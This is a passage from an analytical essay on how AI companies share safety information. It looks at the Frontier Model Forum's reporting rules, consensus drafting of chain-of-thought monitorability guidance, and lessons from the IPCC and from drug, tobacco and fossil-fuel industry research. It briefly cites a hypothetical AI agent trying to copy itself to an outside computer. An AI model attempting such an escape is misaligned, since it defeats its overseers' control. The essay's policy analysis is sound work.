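The secrecy matters more when governments are deciding what companies must report. The May 2026 brief distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority that something has gone wrong. It recommends defining reportable incidents precisely and giving companies enough time to analyse what happened. It also says that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did.

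That is a reasonable concern, and a flood of trivial reports could hide a serious one. But the members would also benefit from narrow reporting duties and longer deadlines. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for less serious incidents and near misses. For example, if an AI agent tried to copy itself to an outside computer and failed, the other five companies might hear about it while the government did not.

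The brief cites aviation as an industry with useful lessons, and US aviation has a way to combine the two aims. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The Forum has published nothing similar from its own exchange.

### Critics and a planned second body

Some commentators distrusted the Forum from the start. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, responded to its launch with "Because self-regulation always goes so well!" In September 2026, a person who had worked with the Forum doubted that founding such groups really solves the problem of governing AI, according to Li Jia's Wallstreetcn article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead with AI Safety Organisation*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The person said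 that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern.

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined.

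The plan suggests the three companies want something the Forum doesn't provide. They may also find it easier to agree without the other members. Li reports that an earlier plan for a joint body with the US government stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His question about who gets to write the rules also applies to the Forum, though he was not talking about it in particular.

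The Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms. It does consult outside experts, and it has invited anyone to comment on its new framework for jailbreaks until 21 December 2026. It will consult its members about the comments before revising the framework.

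## Does drafting by consensus weaken the warning?

A Frontier Model Forum brief has to be acceptable to six companies, and a joint paper to everyone named on it. Such texts can end up with the weakest version of a claim, because it is the only one every party will accept. If four labs put the chance of a certain accident at 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, their average estimate is about 12%, but the strongest warning all four can sign is that the chance is at least 2%.

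A party that dislikes a claim can veto it, or accept it with a hedge such as "where appropriate" that leaves everyone free to ignore it. Drafters can also avoid arguments by writing about a safe subject, such as how to define a risk, instead of an awkward one, such as which company's model poses it. If they can't agree, they can publish nothing. Readers can see a hedge, but they rarely learn of a deleted sentence or an abandoned paper.

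### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose four parties each independently accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim appears only if all four accept it. A true claim then appears 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power) and a false one 0.16% of the time. A reader who starts 50% sure of a claim should be more than 99% sure after seeing it included. If the parties considered the claim and left it out, the reader should drop only to about 37%, because this process also excludes 59% of true claims.

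This assumes that the four parties judge independently, without copying each other or sharing the same mistakes. If three of them followed the fourth, a true claim would survive 80% of the time and a false one 20%. A claim that appears would then be 80% likely to be true, and one that the parties rejected would be 20% likely. Copying therefore makes the published claims less reliable but the omissions more informative.

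Parties may also veto claims for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Suppose each party's lawyers strike out half of the claims it would otherwise accept, whether true or false. Readers can trust the surviving claims just as much as before, since the lawyers remove true and false claims in the same proportion. The text would still be very accurate, but it would now include only 2.6% of true claims, so a claim's absence should lower a reader's confidence that it is true only from 50% to 49%.

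Large groups can't really work like this. If all 41 co-authors had judged every sentence of the 2025 chain-of-thought paper at these rates, a true sentence would have had about a 1 in 9,400 chance of being kept. Most co-authors evidently accepted sentences without much scrutiny, which is how Rohin Shah, a senior author, could later fail to recognise one.

### The paper and the Forum's brief

The Forum published its own brief on chain-of-thought monitorability six months after the joint paper. If companies soften warnings more than their researchers do, the brief's warning should be weaker than the paper's.

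| Subject | Joint paper, July 2025 | Forum brief, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Develop them and agree on standard ones | Much the same |
| Publication | Report results, methods and limitations in system cards once credible evaluations exist | Report results "as appropriate" once standard evaluations exist |
| Use of the scores | Consider them alongside other tests when deciding whether to train or deploy a model | Use them to guide choices of algorithms, data and architecture |
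| Architecture | Consider whether to proceed with a design that lacks readable reasoning, and document the decision if the model is deployed | All else equal, prefer designs that need written reasoning, until other methods offer similar insight |
| Training the chain of thought | No rule; calls for research on the trade-offs | All else equal, prefer not to train it to "look nice" |
| Showing it to users | No recommendation either way | Declines to recommend it |

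The brief is clearly weaker on publication. Korbak and colleagues would excuse a developer from reporting only if the evaluations "demonstrably lack safety value" for its purposes, whereas the brief's "as appropriate" lets each company decide for itself whether to report. The brief's reporting request also doesn't cover methods or limitations. It applies only once standard evaluations exist, and the three leading labs were still using different tests in October 2026. A company could therefore publish nothing and still comply.

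On architecture, the Forum's brief states a preference where the paper only asks developers to think about the question. It calls the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of designs that reason without text. It is also firmer than the paper about training the chain of thought. However, it drops the paper's request that developers document their decision, and its preference is hard to violate because a company that adopts an opaque design can always reply that all else was not "equal," as the brief's wording requires.

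Like the paper, the brief leaves room for exceptions. It describes several of its recommendations as "simply one consideration among many".

In this case, moving from named researchers to companies didn't weaken every recommendation. The brief is weaker where a company would have to publish something outsiders could check, and firmer where it would only have to hold a preference. One would expect this if the companies were protecting themselves, but there are more innocent explanations. The brief is only three pages long, so it has little room for detail. Its drafters also had six more months of research, including OpenAI's evaluations of December 2025. The brief cites the joint paper, so it isn't an independent judgement.

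A single pair of texts isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations or to show how either text changed during drafting. The companies may have removed a stronger request for publication, or nobody may have proposed one.

### Line-by-line approval of climate science

Researchers have been able to compare drafts in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, assesses what scientists know about the climate. Its authors write long reports, each with a short Summary for Policymakers that member governments must approve line by line. According to IPCC (2024), this process makes the statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible", and the authors take part to keep any changes consistent with the underlying report.

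Governments don't edit the full report line by line, so a reader who suspects that they weakened the summary can check it against the chapters. The Forum's briefs don't come with a fuller report to check.

De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how a climate summary can lose force at each stage. When governments approve a report's outline, some try to keep subjects out, and oil-producing countries have objected to the term "fossil fuel". Authors who foresee a dispute may censor themselves. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of one IPCC lead author, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after repeated rounds of critical comments. In the final session, governments may ask for caveats and vaguer terms, and if they can't settle a dispute, they may agree to delete the passage.

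The IPCC's authors also have some power. Governments can rarely change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 report, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative.

About 195 governments take part in approving the IPCC's summaries. If each one independently accepted 99% of true sentences, they would all agree on only 14% of those sentences. Yet the summaries run to thousands of words, so most governments must be letting most sentences through. De Pryck notes that a small group of countries dominates the discussion, and that a sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak.

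*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts of eight summaries with the approved versions. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The researchers also classified 886 changes to one of them, the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's authors made about two-thirds of these changes before the final session, after governments sent written comments, and most were meant to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. Changes during the session more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. Only about 5% of the purposes the researchers assigned to the changes concerned how far to qualify a claim.

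This is good evidence that governments do more than weaken the text. But Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote the 2014 summary, so they were partly judging their own work. Length is also a poor measure of a warning's strength, since caveats make a paragraph longer.

The same study found serious losses on politically sensitive subjects. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions lost three figures and ten panels from other figures, all showing emissions from countries grouped by region or income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the report, said he would have liked more agreement on how well past climate policies had worked. But he denied that governments had turned it into a summary "by policymakers" and said it was still firmly based on the science, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair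 calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

Other sensitive claims survived, including the findings on cumulative emissions in the IPCC's 2013 summary on the physical science. These findings imply that staying below a given temperature leaves the world a limited "carbon budget". China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that objected, and delegates reportedly approved this part last, according to *Changing climate change*. The IPCC authors had heard that some governments would resist and had prepared the underlying chapter accordingly. Mach and colleagues found that the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. The prospect of a veto can lead authors to drop a claim, but it can also lead them to defend it better.

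Line-by-line approval also makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings later. De Pryck considers it one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate, and notes that campaigners now cite the summaries in climate lawsuits. But after approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal that a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

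AI companies could gain something similar from a Forum brief. A regulator could quote the brief's preference for readable reasoning to any of the six members, which would find the brief harder to dismiss than a paper by other companies' researchers. But the regulator could hold a member only to the brief's wording, so a vague request would still be of little use.

### The missing ice

Scientists can also be overcautious without a government veto. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the ocean, because models couldn't simulate it reliably. Satellite and field measurements had already shown parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models indicated.

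*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. According to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the top of the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was lower than in its previous assessment, even though scientists had just learned that they understood ice sheets less well than they thought. The 2007 summary on the physical science didn't mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, although the previous assessment's summary had given a figure for its possible long-term contribution. The full chapters explained the gaps, but these caveats were often "cryptic or lost entirely" in the summaries.

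The IPCC authors had at least four options, according to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013). They could have used the flawed models and warned about the flaws, printed several rough estimates side by side, or presented their range as a probable lower bound. Instead, they assumed that the ice would keep flowing at roughly its recent rate and did not try to forecast a change. Several individual scientists soon published higher estimates of sea-level rise, some as high as 2 metres. The IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time, and some of the alternative methods had not yet been peer reviewed.

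Brysse and colleagues think this is part of a wider tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. False alarms also hurt them more than missed warnings do. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

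Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about future climate change were often more severe than those in IPCC reports. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups writing assessments are more prone to this caution than individuals are, though they say this needs more research.

If they are right, a joint AI paper could understate a danger even if no company interfered with it. But AI researchers face different pressures from people who study ice sheets, because a dramatic claim about AI can make a lab's products look powerful. A group of lab employees might therefore be too cautious about flaws in present models and too bold about what future ones will do.

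The climate evidence is also mixed. Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the working group behind the 2007 range, and other scientists replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that Oppenheimer and colleagues had made several misleading statements, and pointed out that the summary had mentioned the ice-sheet problem in words. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers remember numbers and often ignore qualifications, and that people frequently cited the 59 cm maximum without a caveat.

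Brysse and colleagues found that the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm. But two researchers at Tulane University found the IPCC's mid-1990s projections "remarkably accurate", according to Plaisance (2025), in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The mid-1990s report projected about 8 cm of rise over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9 cm. It underestimated the rise from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, according to *Sea levels are rising as predicted*, so it must have overestimated other sources by at least 1 cm, which brought its total closer to the actual rise.

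Some climate scientists reject the idea that their field has generally underestimated the problem. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. A preprint by Galiani and colleagues finds that IPCC summaries make more extreme claims than the reports they summarise. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, considers the finding potentially very significant but preliminary, because the researchers had not yet released their data.

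That result would not rule out excessive caution about ice sheets, because a summary could exaggerate what its chapters say while the chapters underestimate the danger. There is good evidence that the IPCC was too cautious about ice sheets, and much weaker evidence that consensus makes scientists too cautious in general.

### Recording disagreement

A group can report an extreme possibility without agreeing on how likely it is. The IPCC's sixth assessment did this when it could not rule out that, with very high emissions, unstable ice sheets would raise sea level by more than 15 metres in the distant future (Turner et al., 2023, *Illustrative Multi Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise*). ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) describes a study that urges the IPCC to keep reporting extreme risks in its next assessment, because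 models still can't adequately capture some ice-sheet behaviour.

Another option is to publish a claim along with the names of those who reject it. In the four-party example, exactly three parties accept a true claim 41% of the time, as often as all four do. Exactly three accept a false claim only 2.6% of the time. A reader who started at 50% and learned of a three-to-one split in favor could be 94% sure that the claim was true. If one party can veto the claim, the same reader never sees it and ends up 37% sure that it is true.

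IPCC rules already require the body approving a report to explain differing views if consensus proves impossible, and to record them on request (reprinted in US Environmental Protection Agency, 2016). But governments rarely use this option, and De Pryck notes that they don't like to be named in the summaries. They usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead.

Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* sets out the argument for actively encouraging minority reports. Credible dissent can make an assessment more authoritative because it shows that the process was fair. But many people, including some of the IPCC's critics, believe that proper science ends in unanimity, so they think a single dissent discredits the whole report. An AI company might also refuse to sign a dissent that a rival could quote to its customers, and push for deletion instead.

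Dissent is easier to express when the text gives probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both sign the statement "AI could cause a catastrophe", so the statement hides a large disagreement. The IPCC uses a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It has a separate scale for confidence, which depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, as *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains. Using two scales can cause confusion, and *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) calls the relationship between them ambiguous.

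Scientists may also require too much proof before they say anything. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* recommends that the IPCC routinely use "more likely than not", a phrase that courts also use. A joint AI paper could use the phrase for risks that its authors think probable but can't demonstrate. Precise numbers can mislead, though. The 2007 sea-level range covered only the processes that scientists could model, but readers took it as complete. A probability of losing control of an AI system would be just as misleading if it covered only the failures that labs know how to test for.

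The labs could also report the spread of their views. In the example at the start of this section, the four labs could print their estimates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Readers would learn that one lab is far more worried than the others, and could ask it why. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended something similar for ice sheets in 2007. In expert elicitation, researchers question specialists individually and record each one's estimate, so nobody has to agree on a single figure.

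It is better to collect these estimates before the group starts drafting, because people misjudge what their colleagues think. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* surveyed IPCC authors and found that those who expected very high or very limited warming tended to believe, wrongly, that their views were close to the average. A lead author with unusual views could therefore present them as the consensus in good faith.

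Outside observers can also record how a text changed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin is the only media outlet the IPCC allows into its approval sessions. Its account of the 2023 session shows how the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and others weakened that year's summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. AI companies could let an outsider keep a similar record of their drafting, but their employees might then settle the difficult points before the observer arrived.

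Oppenheimer and colleagues also suggested short reports by small groups of experts, perhaps in competition with one another. The two reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 came close to this. A survey would be more practical for a statement with hundreds of signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* could have asked each signatory how likely it was that labs were close to automating their research, and separately how dangerous that would be. Someone who was sure of the danger but doubtful about the timing could then have said so.

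## What happened when drug, tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did research together?

Like AI companies, drug, tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have worked together on research about the dangers of their own products. Drug companies pooled data that persuaded regulators to accept better safety tests, but tobacco and fossil-fuel companies set up joint bodies that cast doubt on evidence that threatened all of them.

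### Tests for kidney damage

Drug developers have long struggled to spot kidney damage early. The standard blood tests measure creatinine and urea, waste products that build up when the kidneys stop filtering properly, but creatinine rises slowly even after a severe injury. By 2006, several companies had developed safety tests of their own, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could make little use of them because no independent group had validated them.

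That March, a nonprofit called the Critical Path Institute launched the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium with eight drug companies, including Merck, Novartis and Pfizer. Each company would share the details of its tests, and others would try to reproduce the results, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). The institute would then send the results to the FDA. Members could patent tests that came out of the collaboration but had to let other members use them, as Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006) reported.

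Merck and Novartis researchers found new biomarkers (measurable signs) of kidney damage in urine and shared them with the other members of their consortium, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The consortium considered 22 of these biomarkers and put forward seven. Its evidence came from 43 short rat studies, of which Merck ran 20, Novartis 19 and FDA scientists four.

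In each study, researchers gave rats a substance, measured the biomarkers and examined kidney tissue under a microscope to check for damage. They scored each biomarker by the chance that a randomly chosen injured rat would have a more abnormal reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) reports that in the Novartis rats, creatinine scored 0.72 for damage to the kidney's tubules and a new biomarker called KIM-1 scored 0.89. When a rat with this damage was compared with one without it, creatinine ranked them wrongly 28% of the time and KIM-1 11% of the time. For damage to the kidney's filters, creatinine scored only 0.55 and a protein called cystatin C scored 0.90, although just 41 rats had this damage.

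US and European regulators accepted all seven biomarkers in 2008, but only for voluntary use in animal studies, alongside the older tests. They declined to approve the biomarkers for routine monitoring of people in drug trials.

The FDA's reviewers explained why in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009). Pathologists usually knew each rat's treatment when they judged its tissue, which could have made the biomarkers look more accurate than they were. They also examined only one thin slice of one kidney per rat. In the FDA's own experiments, KIM-1 rose less than creatinine at the highest dose of mercury, even though the kidneys were badly damaged. One possible reason is that dying cells make less of the protein. If so, KIM-1 could understate some of the worst injuries.

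The companies also did less cross-checking than the 2006 plan had suggested. Only two toxic drugs, cisplatin and gentamicin, were tested by all three laboratories. According to the European Medicines Agency's summary, KIM-1 was the only new biomarker that more than one laboratory measured. For each of the other six, the new animal data came from a single company, so the consortium's name on the submission didn't mean that rivals had reproduced the results.

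Readers know about these weaknesses because the regulators could ask for more data. The consortium supplied results for individual animals only after the FDA's reviewers requested them. Blank and colleagues could then run their own analyses, and they also compared the companies' tissue readings with those of an independent pathologist.

Approval for use in people took another ten years. In 2018, the FDA accepted a panel of six biomarkers for detecting kidney injury in early trials with healthy volunteers, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. Three of the six were among the original seven. *Biomarkers in osteoarthritis* credits the approval to a second consortium, which had worked with the first, and notes that the panel responds before the damage becomes irreversible.

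Companies had good reason to want accurate tests. If a test misses kidney damage, a drug can fail later in an expensive human trial, and a false alarm may lead the company to abandon a drug that would have sold well. Consortium staff make a similar argument in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015), writing that companies, regulators and the public all gain when regulators accept a biomarker. The results also posed little threat to existing products, since doctors already knew that cisplatin and gentamicin could harm the kidneys.

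### Pooling rare reactions

Some drug reactions are so rare that no single company or hospital sees enough cases to study them. The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium, another nonprofit, pooled cases to look for DNA variants that make such reactions more likely. Its funders have included the Wellcome Trust, a charity, and the drug companies AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Novartis and Pfizer, according to *Shared Genetic Risk Factors Across Carbamazepine-Induced Hypersensitivity Reactions*.

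That study shows why pooling was necessary. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause severe skin reactions and liver injury. The researchers had only 43 European patients with the skin reactions and 12 with the liver injury. They compared these patients' DNA with that of thousands of other people. One variant of an immune system gene, HLA-A*31:01, multiplied the odds of each reaction by about seven or eight. The estimate for liver injury is very imprecise because it rests on 12 people.

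The consortium's policy was to share its data with qualified outside researchers as well as its funders, so other scientists could check a reported link or combine the data with their own cases.

Progress across the field has still been slow. Daly (2024), in *Genetic and Genomic Approaches to the Study of Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, finds only two main examples, both involving antibiotics, in which researchers have identified a genetic risk, replicated it and understood how it causes the injury. Researchers have also made some progress on other drugs, but sharing data couldn't make up for the small number of patients.

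A company might welcome or fear this kind of result. A genetic test that identified people at high risk could keep a useful drug on the market, but the finding would also help confirm that the drug had injured people. The funders probably had little to lose from studies of carbamazepine, because it was decades old and its dangers were well known.

### The vaccine pledge

Rivals can also jointly promise how they will treat evidence they don't have yet. On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study" (Dyer, 2020). A Phase 3 study is a large trial, usually the last before a company applies for approval. The nine companies included Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson.

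With the US presidential election eight weeks away, the companies wanted to reassure the public that they wouldn't seek premature approval under pressure from the Trump administration, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*.

Much of the pledge committed the companies to things they already had to do, such as to "continue to adhere to high scientific and ethical standards" (BioUtah, *Drug Companies Pledge to Stand with Vaccine Science*, 2020). But they also promised not to apply to regulators before completing enough of a Phase 3 trial, which anyone could check. That promise made it easier for each company to wait, because it had less reason to fear that another signatory would apply first with weaker evidence.

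Pfizer and BioNTech applied to the FDA on 20 November 2020 and Moderna followed ten days later. Their Phase 3 trials had enrolled about 43,000 and 30,000 people, and both vaccines prevented roughly 95% of symptomatic cases. The FDA authorised them in December. Russia, whose vaccine developer hadn't signed the pledge, had approved its vaccine in August before running a Phase 3 trial.

The pledge probably did not change the timing by itself. In October, the FDA told companies it expected about two months of safety data after the final dose for at least half of the participants in a trial. That made it almost impossible for them to apply before the election, whatever they had promised. But the pledge publicly committed the companies to a standard before they knew their results or could tell which of them would benefit from lowering it.

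Most joint statements about AI contain nothing this easy to check. Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* support building the option to slow down, but they haven't promised to act by a certain date or to wait for a particular test result.

### How company funding affects results

Drug companies don't usually fund research through projects like these. Most of the evidence on sponsorship comes from trials in which a company tests its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined comparisons of company-funded studies with others. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

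Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as studies without company funding to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). There was too little evidence on side effects to show a difference.

We can't tell from these ratios how far to discount a company's results. Suppose independent researchers test equal numbers of good and bad drugs, and get favourable results for 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Half of their trials then have favourable results, and a drug with a favourable result has an 80% chance of being good. With a ratio of 1.27, companies would get favourable results in 63.5% of trials.

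If companies test the same mix of drugs and all their extra favourable results come from bad drugs, a drug with a favourable result has only a 63% chance of being good. But companies might instead run equally honest trials on better drugs. If 72.5% of their drugs are good, they would get the same 63.5% rate of favourable results, and a drug with a favourable result would have a 91% chance of being good.

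Lundh and colleagues found one sign that bias explains some of the difference. Company-funded studies drew conclusions that matched their results less often than other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), and choosing better drugs wouldn't explain that mismatch.

Ordinary checks on a study's methods may not reveal the problem. Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies were no worse on most standard measures of bias and did better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* gives a similar example from reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding, yet about the same share of each group had a high risk of bias. Four reviews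 are too few for a precise estimate.

Adding a non-industry funder might reduce bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The other funders may have made the trials more rigorous, or they may have been drawn to riskier ideas. Only five of the 409 trials made their data available to others.

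None of these studies measured what happens when competitors fund research together. They are a rough starting point for judging an AI lab's tests of its own model, but less useful when labs test each other's models, because a bad result could help the lab that ran the test.

### The tobacco industry's research committee

Tobacco companies acted together when research began to threaten the whole industry. Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, and stronger studies followed in 1950. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the evidence for his employer. He concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link, but the company didn't publish his review.

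In January 1954, most of the big US tobacco companies and several growers' groups published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration". They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", with advice from scientists who had no stake in the cigarette industry.

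The tobacco companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to run this research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had persuaded them that funding science to create doubt would work better than rejecting it. The historian Allan Brandt describes the same strategy in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012). Denying the evidence would have made the companies look self-interested, but by calling for more research they could look responsible and imply that the question was still open.

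The committee's first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who thought heredity was a major cause of cancer. Under Little, it funded a lot of basic biology and much less work on whether cigarettes caused disease. Little's deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, his move to the committee put him in a position to help the tobacco industry learn the sugar industry's methods of manipulating science.

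Many of the scientists who received grants did good work and published it freely. Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's 1989 grant holders, and most of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The companies didn't need to corrupt these scientists to benefit from funding them, because they could point to the millions they were spending as proof of good faith while directing most of the money to research that couldn't show cigarettes were harmful.

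Internal documents show that this was deliberate. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public had already heard. The companies' lawyers also chose some of the council's projects because they would be useful in lawsuits. The council closed as part of the industry's 1998 settlement with US states. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

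Tobacco companies also had a say in the choice of research questions when they worked with a government body. The US National Cancer Institute invited them onto the committee that planned its research into less hazardous cigarettes. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the institute assumed that the companies wanted to sell safer products and hoped they would cooperate if approached positively. The institute gave the industry a role in planning research, whereas the regulators in the kidney project ruled on evidence that companies had submitted.

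### The Global Climate Coalition

Fossil-fuel companies and their customers also stood to gain from doubt about climate change. The Global Climate Coalition began in June 1989 inside the National Association of Manufacturers, a US business group, and had 79 members at its peak in 1991. They included electric utilities, railways, carmakers, and coal, oil and chemical companies. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, describes how the coalition lobbied against mandatory emissions cuts, mainly by arguing that the science was uncertain and the cuts would be expensive.

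The Global Climate Coalition did little research of its own. A committee of its members' scientists and other specialists followed other people's work and advised on what the coalition could claim. In December 1995, the committee's co-chair, Lenny Bernstein of Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science. He wrote that the science of the greenhouse effect and the "potential impact" of human emissions on the climate were "well established and cannot be denied", according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*.

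Bernstein also wrote about five pages on contrarian scientists' arguments and found that they "do not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model". The committee removed those pages before publication. In its bulletin that same month, the coalition cited some of the scientists he had criticised and told readers there was "no credible scientific evidence" that human activity had caused climatic changes, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019).

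The center criticizes the industry, but it has published the documents themselves, many of which came from lawsuits involving carmakers. The documents support a slightly narrower charge than some accounts make. Brulle writes that the coalition's scientists had shown human-driven climate change to be an established fact, but the sentence most often quoted from Bernstein describes the *potential* impact of emissions. Someone could accept that and still doubt that researchers had already detected human-caused warming. The coalition's clearest deception was to keep promoting contrarian arguments after its own expert had explained why they failed.

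In April 2009, the New York Times contrasted the draft with a public background paper in which the coalition disputed the science. A week later, the editors corrected the article, adding that the coalition had later distributed another version, in which it accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and disputed only how much and how fast. According to the editors' note, which a reader posted below an article by Burton, the coalition continued to question whether the evidence justified sharp cuts in emissions. Andrew Revkin, who wrote the Times article, told SEJournal that the correction undermined his main example of doublespeak but not the story of the deleted pages.

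All of the climate science was already public, so anyone could have checked Bernstein's reasoning. But outsiders couldn't know that Bernstein, a Mobil scientist working for the coalition, found the science convincing. That would have been useful evidence, because he was admitting something against his employer's interest. His view became public more than a decade later, after the coalition had disbanded.

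In 1996, the coalition accused the IPCC of doing much the same thing. It claimed that Ben Santer, lead author of an IPCC chapter, had improperly removed references to uncertainty from it, and circulated a memo with "scientific cleansing" in its title. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, called the allegations "completely unjustified".

The coalition also made its support look broader than it was. Of the 45 people with ties to the coalition who took part in the UN climate conference in July 1996, only 28 registered as its delegates. The other 17 registered with eight other organisations, according to the Climate Investigations Center. A government official who heard the same argument from all nine groups might have thought they had reached it independently.

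BP left the coalition in October 1996, saying that policy should be considered once society took the possible link between greenhouse gases and climate change seriously, even without conclusive proof. Eight other corporations followed by 2000, including Ford, which later cited the scientific consensus as its reason for changing its position. But Brulle notes that shareholders and campaigners were pressing companies to leave, and that many thought the US Senate would never approve the Kyoto climate treaty anyway. The departures therefore gave outsiders only modest evidence of what the companies believed about the science, though better evidence than the coalition's joint statements did.

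### Why the results differed

The companies that funded the drug consortia also run trials of their own products, and the evidence suggests some bias in those trials. So the consortia probably did better than the tobacco and climate groups because of how each project worked, not because their funders had better character.

| Joint project | Who could check the evidence | Who chose the questions | What an unwelcome result would do |
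|---|---|---|---|
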